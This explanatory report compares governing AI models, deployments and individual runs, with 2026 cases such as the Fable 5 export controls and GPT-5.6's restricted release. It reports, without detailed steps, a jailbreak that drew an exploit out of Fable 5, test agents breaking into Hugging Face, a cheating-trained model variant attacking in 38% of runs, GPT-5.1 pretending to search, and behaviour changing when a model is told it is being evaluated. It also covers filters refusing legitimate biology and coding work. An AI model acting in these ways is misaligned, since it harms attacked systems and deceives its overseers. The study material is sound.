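# Levels of AI governance: certifying models, regulating deployments and reviewing individual runs

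## What can AI governance act on: a model, a deployment or a run?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, company rules and technical controls that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns generative AI systems, which produce text, images, computer code or other content and increasingly carry out whole tasks by operating other software. Any rule for such a system needs a target. A government can decide whether a company may release a particular AI model. A company can publish a policy on what it will do and permit. A regulator or an employer can approve one use of AI and forbid another. A person or a program can also check a single piece of work while the AI does it or afterwards. People who agree that AI needs oversight often disagree about which of these decisions to rely on most. The disagreement began to have practical consequences in 2026,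 when the US government restricted two named models and researchers published several schemes for checking what AI systems do task by task.

A bank might use an AI system to write its quarterly report. The system reads customer records, looks things up on the web, drafts the report and emails it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses almost the same example. A language model, a network trained to predict and generate text, picks each step as the work proceeds, and nobody at the bank scripts the order. A system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools is called an agent.

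### Model, system, deployment and run

A model is a trained neural network. Training adjusts its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine which output follows from which input. These usually stay fixed after release. A system is what a user deals with, and it combines one or more models with an interface, instructions, tools, data sources and filters. Sun, Parker and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), and found that definitions often leave the boundary between model and system ambiguous. They propose that something belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. They also count the architecture, the exact specification of how to compute with those parameters, as part of the model.

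The weights pass this test, and so does an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights that a company attaches to an existing model to specialise it. The system prompt (the bank's standing instructions to its agent), the customer database and the setting that controls how random the output is all fail because they contain no trained parameters. Some filters that screen inputs and outputs are trained classifiers, which pass, while others are simple rules, which fail. EU law draws a similar distinction. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model becomes a system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Companies use the terms more loosely. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, as Sun and colleagues point out, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters in the product.

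A deployment is a system that a particular organisation has put to work for a particular purpose. The bank's report-writer is one deployment, and a customer chatbot run by the bank on the same model would be another. The bank is the deployer, and the organisation that trained the model is the developer.

A run is one execution of the system on one task, from the request to the final output or action. Producing the first-quarter report is one run, and producing the second-quarter report is another. Engineers also speak of a training run, which is the computation at the developer that creates a model by changing its weights. An ordinary run applies the weights without changing them, which is called inference. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines inference as generating outputs from a given input by applying what the AI learnt in training. One run of an agent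 usually contains many inferences, with database queries, web requests and emails in between.

A run's execution path is the ordered series of steps it takes. Kaptein and colleagues describe paths that range from a handful of steps to thousands, and they stress that the same agent may take a different path each time it is given the same task. In March the bank's agent might read only summary totals. In June it might open individual customer files to explain an odd figure, then copy a customer's name into the draft and from there into the email. Reading a database and sending an email are each harmless alone, but here they combine to cause a leak that only someone who can see both steps can find.

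Courts and regulators have already had to decide which layer was at fault. In the Chinese AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues review, a court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added at the system level drew out the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model. The service came back after OpenAI added disclosures. These changed the service but not the model's weights, where the data may have remained embedded.

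### How much one decision covers

Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, observe that a single company used to design an advanced model and deploy it for a single purpose, whereas now one company tends to develop a model and many others adapt it. Suppose, for illustration, that one model has 2,000 deployments, each making a million runs a year. A decision about the model then covers two billion runs a year, a decision about the bank's deployment covers a million, and a decision about the June report covers one.

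Information about the particular use, however, increases from the model to the deployment to the run. An evaluator who tests the model before release can measure what it can do under test conditions, but cannot examine the bank's instructions, database or mailing list, which may not exist yet. Even the model's abilities are not fully known at that point. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note that the same model reliably does better on many tasks when it has more computing time, and that the software around a model adds abilities. When the bank approves the deployment, it knows the tools, the permissions and the law that applies, but not what the agent will find on the web in June. Whoever checks the June run can see the actual file and recipient, but may have only seconds to decide.

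The more a decision covers, the further a mistake in it spreads. If an evaluator wrongly clears a model, the error affects every deployment of it, whereas the damage from wrongly passing one email may stop at that email. But reviewing runs means that someone has to make that judgement again for each one.

### Who decides, and when

To certify a model, an official body or an evaluator it recognises examines the model before release and formally finds that it meets a stated standard. The United States has moved towards certification without passing a law that requires it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access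 to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary and does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models by name, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and members of Congress from both parties asked it to explain its legal authority and technical evaluations (Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime in practice. Congress may yet write one into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills under consideration in early December that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require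 approval before the release of any advanced model.

A static policy is a published document on how AI will or may be used, such as a developer's safety framework or a bank's rules for its staff. Because the policy is public, customers, journalists and regulators can hold its author to it. But a policy does not check individual runs. If a bank's policy forbids sending customer data outside the bank, an agent can still email that data out unless some other mechanism enforces the rule.

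The third proposal attaches evidence and review to each use or run. For uses, Mökander and colleagues recommend continuous audits of an application's purpose, legal compliance and effects over time. For runs, the proposals centre on software outside the agent that examines each step or output. Abak (2026) describes *AIREP*, an experimental format for run records in which the possible directives are to release an output, block it, defer it, redact it, pass it to a human or kill the process. Abak contrasts these records with model cards, which document a model's characteristics but not individual events.

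The company itself is a fourth possible target. Ball and Ramakrishnan would let a developer's total spending on AI research or computing trigger its legal duties, whatever the properties of any one model. Some US policy already targets companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's task force on superintelligence, SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

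| Target | Who decides | When | What the decision can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A government body or an evaluator it recognises; the developer, where the scheme is voluntary | After training and before release | Release of that model, to everyone or to some recipients |
| Published policy | The developer or deployer that writes it, sometimes because a law requires one | Before use, and at each revision | Nothing directly; outsiders can hold the author to it |
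| Deployment | The deployer, or a regulator responsible for that kind of use | Before deployment, then at intervals or continuously | One organisation's use, or a whole category of use |
| Run | A program that applies the deployer's rules, or a human reviewer | Before a step takes effect, between steps, or after the run | One action or one run; afterwards, only a repetition |
| Company | A legislature or regulator | Throughout the company's work | Unsafe practices, including work on unreleased models |

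In the bank example, each target raises different questions. An evaluator of the model would test whether it has abilities that would be dangerous no matter who used it, and how easily hidden instructions on a web page can mislead it. A reader of the bank's policy would look for a rule on customer data in outgoing messages. Whoever approves the deployment would ask whether this agent needs access to customer records and an outside mailbox at the same time. A reviewer of the June run would compare what the agent read that day with what it is about to send. An auditor of the model's developer would examine how the company tests and secures its models and how it assigns responsibility when something goes wrong.

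### What the sides disagree about

Part of the disagreement is over who bears the burden of regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that regulating uses means checking everyone's use of everything, whereas developers can comply with a rule about the technology and leave their customers free. Dean Ball quotes and rejects this argument in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a May 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He distinguishes regulating models, regulating each anticipated use, and regulating conduct, which would treat fraud the same way whatever tool was used to commit it.

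Ball's test case is the EU AI Act's ban on inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools, which has exceptions for medical and safety purposes. OpenAI had just shown its model GPT-4o guessing a researcher's mood through a phone camera. The ban can make it unlawful to use that ability in an office but not at home, although a human colleague may read a face in either place. A conduct rule would treat the bank's leaked record the same way whether a clerk or an agent sent it, but it would mostly apply after the leak. Punishment after a mass-casualty attack is a poor substitute for prevention, and in 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan set out a structure for preventive regulation of the largest developers. They add that rules on uses can also burden developers, because compliance costs deter customers from adopting AI.

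The sides also have different harms in mind. Toner and Fist's *Regulating the AI Frontier* drew on workshops held in 2023, when model-level proposals included a registry of large models, mandatory tests before deployment and licences to train. It warned that discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not come mainly from the most advanced systems, so rules for those systems would miss them. A 2026 Hoover Institution paper argues that calls for regulation conflate the domestic application of AI, which governments can broadly regulate, with the development of more capable systems around the world, where traditional regulation is less effective. In the case of the bank's agent, testing the model's hacking ability would not reveal that the June report names a customer, and a reviewer at the bank could not learn from that report whether the same model is helping someone else break into a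 power company. Mökander and colleagues call the choice between auditing applications and auditing further upstream a false dichotomy, because some risks arise only in the application, while others, such as those from the choice of training data, are easier to manage at the source.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a certificate issued at one moment fails for systems that change between measurements. They would certify processes and continuous monitoring instead. Kaptein and colleagues argue that even an unchanged agent can take a different path each time, so there is no single behaviour to verify beforehand. Ordinary access permissions do not solve this, because an agent allowed to read the database and send email can leak data without exceeding either permission. *SARC* (2026), another framework for governing agents, also concludes that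 governance should apply to the running system, but it starts from the individual constraint and examines where in the agent's cycle of work a program can enforce it.

These arguments are based on how agents work. Kaptein and colleagues present a conceptual framework without experiments, and two of the three list an affiliation with the company Kyvvu. Their observation that paths vary hardly needs an experiment, but the framework leaves open the empirical question of whether checks on individual runs catch enough violations at a price a bank would pay.

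## How is a model cleared for release, and what does that cost?

Clearing a model for release takes four steps. A trigger selects the models that need attention, evaluators test them, the developer documents the results, and someone decides whether the model may be released. Full certification would also need a stated standard and an official with the power to refuse release. The EU has a legal trigger and compulsory tests, but it leaves the release decision to the developer. China has something close to an approval, though it applies to services offered to the public. The United States set up a voluntary review in June 2026 and within weeks used other means to hold back two companies' models.

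### What triggers a review

Most rules select models by training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. A standard estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, a large model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training run took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

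That total is above the European threshold and below the American one. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. SB 1047, a California bill, used the same threshold as Biden's order. Critics objected that the bill would soon cover ordinary models because computing gets cheaper. As Ball and Ramakrishnan recount, the bill's sponsors then added a second condition, a training cost of at least $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, but California's later disclosure law kept the 10^26 threshold.

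The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of cyber ability to decide which models the US order of 2 June 2026 covers. The order sets no computation threshold.

### What the EU and China require

Under the EU AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

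A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out the details. Companies that sign it write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they release it in the EU. They do not have to wait for an answer, so the developer judges whether its model is safe enough. The Commission can later demand information, evaluate the model, or require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Act gives the Commission these powers from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

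The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before deployment, with developers taking part voluntarily. Even this gives government a more institutionalised role than the American order does, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, an analysis from the law firm Skadden.

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The provincial cyberspace office reviews the filing and passes it to the national Cyberspace Administration. A technical standard from February 2024 set pass marks for the company's own tests. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or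 more that covers 31 kinds of risk, the first of which is political content, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

In practice the filing works much like a licence, because a public service cannot launch without completing it. By the end of 2024 the national office had accepted filings for 302 services. Companies that use an already filed model complete a simpler local registration. The measures exempt uses that do not reach the public, so a Chinese bank would have to file or register a customer chatbot but could run an internal report-writing tool without doing either.

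| Regime | Trigger | Before release | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | Notification, tests, risk assessment and documentation | The developer; the Commission can act afterwards |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Classified cyber benchmark | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | The developer, under the order itself |
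| China's filing | Public service able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment against set pass marks | The cyberspace authorities |

### Why training computation became a weaker proxy

A computation threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. But it measures the effort that goes into training, and nobody has shown that models above 10^26 operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law uses rough proxies all the time, but they argue that this one is getting worse.

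Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 to reason at length before answering. Generating each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning uses about a hundred times as much computation on its answer as one that writes 500. This computation improves the answers but isn't counted in the training total. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, although coding is the skill that matters most for cyberattacks. A system can also run dozens of such small models in parallel, each below the threshold.

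The total computation used in training has become harder to define. Developers once used about 99% of it for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later training stages took 10 to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used to generate artificial training data, work repeated after a training run crashes, and experiments that bring no improvement. If a model keeps learning after release, all of its ordinary use might count as training. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, it is unclear whether a new model built on that design should also be covered. Different states could answer these questions differently, and companies could count their computation in ways that keep them just under the threshold.

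Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, the training computation total includes generating synthetic data, fine-tuning and other work meant to improve the model before deployment. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, so a model like o1-mini could still be covered in the EU. But the total still excludes computation at the time of use, and case-by-case designation loses much of the certainty that made a numerical threshold appealing.

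An alternative is to test models directly for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for them. The American cyber benchmark partly avoids this problem because the government measures the model's abilities, but the developer still chooses whether to submit the model.

### The events of June 2026

The American review grew out of smaller arrangements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department signed agreements in early May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A draft order that month would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model, while some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

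The order President Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days. Under the White House text, the developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. Public release comes after that, and the order sets no limit on the partner stage.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor exchanges and block dangerous requests or answers.

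On 12 June Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

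The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had induced Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which by its account blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

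Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit the model to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which called this the first such request to an American company before a release. OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it opened the model to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company, but OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI also said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

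The government then lifted the restrictions in stages. It let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and ended the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after further government tests and what chief executive Sam Altman called "many changes" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

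The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

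### Licensing in fact, and the security case

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, argued when the order came out that its voluntary scheme was really compulsory pre-approval. On 26 June, with Fable 5 withdrawn and GPT-5.6 restricted, he wrote in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that events had proved him right. He also complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

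The legal details complicate his first claim. The government used export-control powers, not the June order, to pull Fable 5 after its release, and it only requested a delay for GPT-5.6. But the order's clause against mandatory licensing limits only what the section on frontier models authorises, so an agency can still use another law, as OpenAI had just seen one do. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* relays an Axios report, citing a person familiar with the process, that Commerce then approved the model's wider release. "Licensing in fact" is a fair description of what happened to these models in these weeks. It is harder to tell whether it fits the finished framework while the terms are secret.

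The security case starts with what the models can do. Anthropic says its Mythos 5 is better than every other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 runs on the same network, so only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. An official who has just learned of a hole in those safeguards cannot be sure it is small. An unnamed source gave Axios a similar reason for the GPT-5.6 request, saying that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. A staged release also gives power grid operators and banks time to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers get the same tool.

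It is unclear how much time a ban gains. The security researcher Bruce Schneier expects rival frontier models within a few months and comparable open ones within a year, so he argues that a ban can only delay the problem (Schneier, 2026, *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*). In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models lag by six to seven months in cyber ability. A delay of that length helps if defenders use it. But it is much less of a justification for the Fable 5 shutdown if Anthropic is right that weaker models already on the market could do everything in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence.

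Anthropic does not object to government blocking in principle, but it wants the power to come from a statute with a transparent process based on technical facts. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the June order as a possible foundation for such a statute. The order rules out an "FDA for AI", a body that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but it creates the benchmark such a body would need.

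### What clearance costs

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 spent 13 in restricted preview. Even short delays matter to developers, Ball argues in a passage quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), because a frontier model earns back much of its training cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. He adds that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve the hundred companies a government might approve. The argument about early earnings is weaker if every leading American developer waits equally long, because none falls behind the others. They would still lose ground to Chinese and open models that don't go through the review.

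Users also bear some of the burden. The policy is meant to help defenders, but they lost access along with everyone else. Anthropic also acknowledges that its new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Little public evidence shows whether governments have enough evaluators. Before the launch of Fable 5, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and Amazon's researchers still found a way past them within days. Anthropic has since promised staff and computing power for government testing, which adds capacity but makes the government partly dependent on a company it tests. The EU's code of practice asks for independent outside evaluators but excuses developers that search and find none qualified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards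 Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from developers, though an extra assessor would add time and expense.

Makers of open models and many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the American framework. A small company that reaches the frontier would need secure facilities and perhaps staff with security clearances, which Levi and colleagues advise developers to arrange early. They add that companies that stay out of the framework may be at a disadvantage for government contracts.

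Such a company may also know less about the rules than its larger rivals do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the text. It also repeats a report that the August previews generally excluded smaller and open-source companies. However, sources told Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that a variety of smaller companies did attend. The previews therefore probably did not exclude all smaller companies, but anyone who did not attend still cannot read the text.

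Secrecy also concentrates discretion in the NSA's director, who both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on errors, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. There are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. During the GPT-5.6 preview, the list of approved organisations was secret and organisations had no way to apply, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them. There are good reasons to classify the test questions, since publishing a test of hacking skill would help both hackers and developers who want to game the test. Those reasons do not apply to the definition of a covered model, the criteria for partners or a route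 of appeal. A column in Semafor points out that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines and cars, but suggests that officials probably have not yet worked out much of a method for AI models.

### What a single decision buys

Model-level review is attractive because it needs few decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies that build frontier systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. An agency can know all of these companies, and their engineers understand the models better than any customer does. A tendency to deceive, for instance, would arise in training, and the bank in the earlier example could neither detect nor remove it. If the developer deals with such risks once, the bank, a hospital or a two-person company can use the model without studying them. How well a test before release predicts what happens in those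 places is a separate question.

A release decision also comes too late for some harms. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company using an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, and they see such risks as a reason to supervise the developer as a whole.

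The Fable 5 case shows that a single decision about a model can affect all of its users. A dispute over one report on a few software flaws led to the shutdown of a product that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use. Anthropic then fixed the bypass for every user with one new classifier, and no customer had to change anything.

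## How much does a test of a model say about its use?

Developers usually test a model before a company, such as a bank, connects it to customer records or a mailbox. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this upstream safety, which covers what a model can do in general and the controls its developer can add. In downstream safety, engineers assess a product in the setting where people will use it, as they have long done with aircraft and medical equipment. The paper uses a humanoid robot as an example. In a care home, the robot may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so it needs a limit on the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near.

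Engineers sometimes assess a part without knowing where it will be used, and one car-safety standard allows this. Considering every possible arrangement is harder than analysing one real design. One of the authors met this problem when advising on an electric motor. Some cars might have one motor on the rear axle and one on each front wheel, while others might have only a pair at the back. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

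### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. In their main example, someone asks a model to write an email that tells an employee of a named company that a project deadline is close and asks them to open the attached file. A project manager might send that email, and so might a criminal who attaches malware. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model never receives, so it has no basis for refusing one request and accepting the other. It could ask what the email is for, but a criminal can lie. A model that refused every such request would be useless for office work and marketing.

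Testers at the developer face the same limit. They can measure how persuasive a model's emails are, but not how many will carry malware. Narayanan and Kapoor's own small tests, which found that models write convincing emails tailored to a particular person, have this limit too. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most of the defence where the attack arrives, in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

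Their claim is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They concede that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse to produce them. They still want people to test models, but as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They think outsiders should lead this testing because a developer that finds a harmful use it cannot prevent would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

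In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, while O'Keefe asks where a safety measure does the most good. A measure can be worthwhile by O'Keefe's standard even if it blocks many harmless requests.

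Biology shows how both views can be right. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a model would be certain not to help bioterrorists only if it refused to assist with any bioengineering. In 2026 Anthropic partly did this. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that filters on the Fable models block a large fraction of questions in areas such as virology, toxicology and drug design, and that the company does not recommend these models for professional biology research. The filters therefore have the drawback that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, which is that they hinder legitimate work. Anthropic accepted this drawback for every customer because it considers the models' ability in biology dangerous enough to justify it, and that is the kind of upstream measure O'Keefe defends.

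Cybersecurity is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2024 they cited research they had coauthored, which found that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, but models did not yet have the hacking skill of Mythos 5. Their point about context holds, because a model still can't distinguish a defender from an attacker who asks for the same scan. But a wrong guess about context now does more damage, which strengthens the case for limiting who has access to a model's hacking ability.

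### What only the developer can stop, and what it cannot see

An upstream decision matters most when a developer is about to publish a model's weights. A company that hosts its own model can add a filter, suspend an account or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Once the weights are public, it can't do any of this to other people's copies. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model without filters and train it further to stop it refusing requests.

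Narayanan and Kapoor themselves count monitoring as an advantage of closed models. A host can look back over hundreds of queries from one account, which is much easier than judging a single query as it arrives. They would require everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This rule could cover companies that rent out open models but would do little about a criminal who runs one on a private machine. An email scanner still works against that criminal. If no such defence exists for a harm after the model is released, the release decision is the last chance to prevent it.

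Other risks, such as a student submitting the model's essay as homework, arise only after the developer has run its tests, so those tests cannot reveal them. Rare failures are also easy to miss. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test with 1 million realistic conversations has about a 10% chance of including such a failure, while a billion conversations on a deployed service would include about a hundred on average. A tester can find the failure much faster, but only after thinking of what might trigger it.

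### What changes after the test

The bank adds its own instructions, and even one sentence can change a test result. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers began every prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour, and the bias they were measuring fell sharply in almost every model. A page of standing instructions from a bank could plausibly shift behaviour at least as much, in either direction.

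Tools make new kinds of failure possible. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". A test that gave the model no browser could not have shown this. Williams and colleagues add that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. An agent also reads material that nobody had written at the time of the test, such as a web page published on the morning of the run. Anthropic's filters for Fable check files and search results as well as the user's message, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

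Later training can change a model more deeply. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a simplified simulation of the July attack on Hugging Face. Eight Anthropic models, including Opus 4.8, never carried out the attack. Researchers had also trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged it to cheat on its tasks, and this variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Opus 4.8's result would have been a poor guide to the variant's behavior.

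The host matters too, because different hosts can run the same weights with different settings and filters. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) therefore compared two versions of an open Chinese model. One ran on its maker's service with a filter and step-by-step reasoning switched on, and the other ran on another company's service with neither.

### When a different model answers

A user of a hosted service may not get the model that the evaluators tested. Sometimes the service tells the user about the switch. When a filter flags a request to a Fable model, Anthropic's apps by default pass it to a less capable Opus model, show a notice and label the answer. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Customers who connect their own software to the model have to set up this switching themselves.

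When Fable 5 launched in June, one of its safeguards limited the model's usefulness for some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made these requests switch visibly to Opus 4.8. The company explained that it had wanted to release the model quickly, and that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it. An evaluator who tested Fable 5 on ordinary tasks would have learned little about how it responded to the affected requests.

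Other providers may substitute a model to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a version with extra training, and an unrelated model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for substitution among unofficial resellers, which offer cheaper access or serve countries that the developers do not. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tested three popular ones in depth. They compared answers to specially chosen prompts with the known answering patterns of different models. Of 24 connections sold under a model's name, 11 failed this check, though it is probabilistic and cannot prove which model replied. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through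 the resellers. These findings do not apply to official services, but a hospital that relied on the official score while using one of these resellers would greatly overestimate the accuracy of the answers it received.

*API-TAIL* (2026) explains that a provider is harder to catch if it substitutes another model for only a small share of requests, because most answers still come from the advertised model. If it does this for a random 2% of requests, an auditor who sends 50 prompts has a 36% chance of never reaching the substitute. An odd answer is weak evidence of substitution, since honest hosts run the same model with different settings. Stronger evidence would have to come from inside the service, such as a signed receipt that names the model.

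### How closely test results match real use

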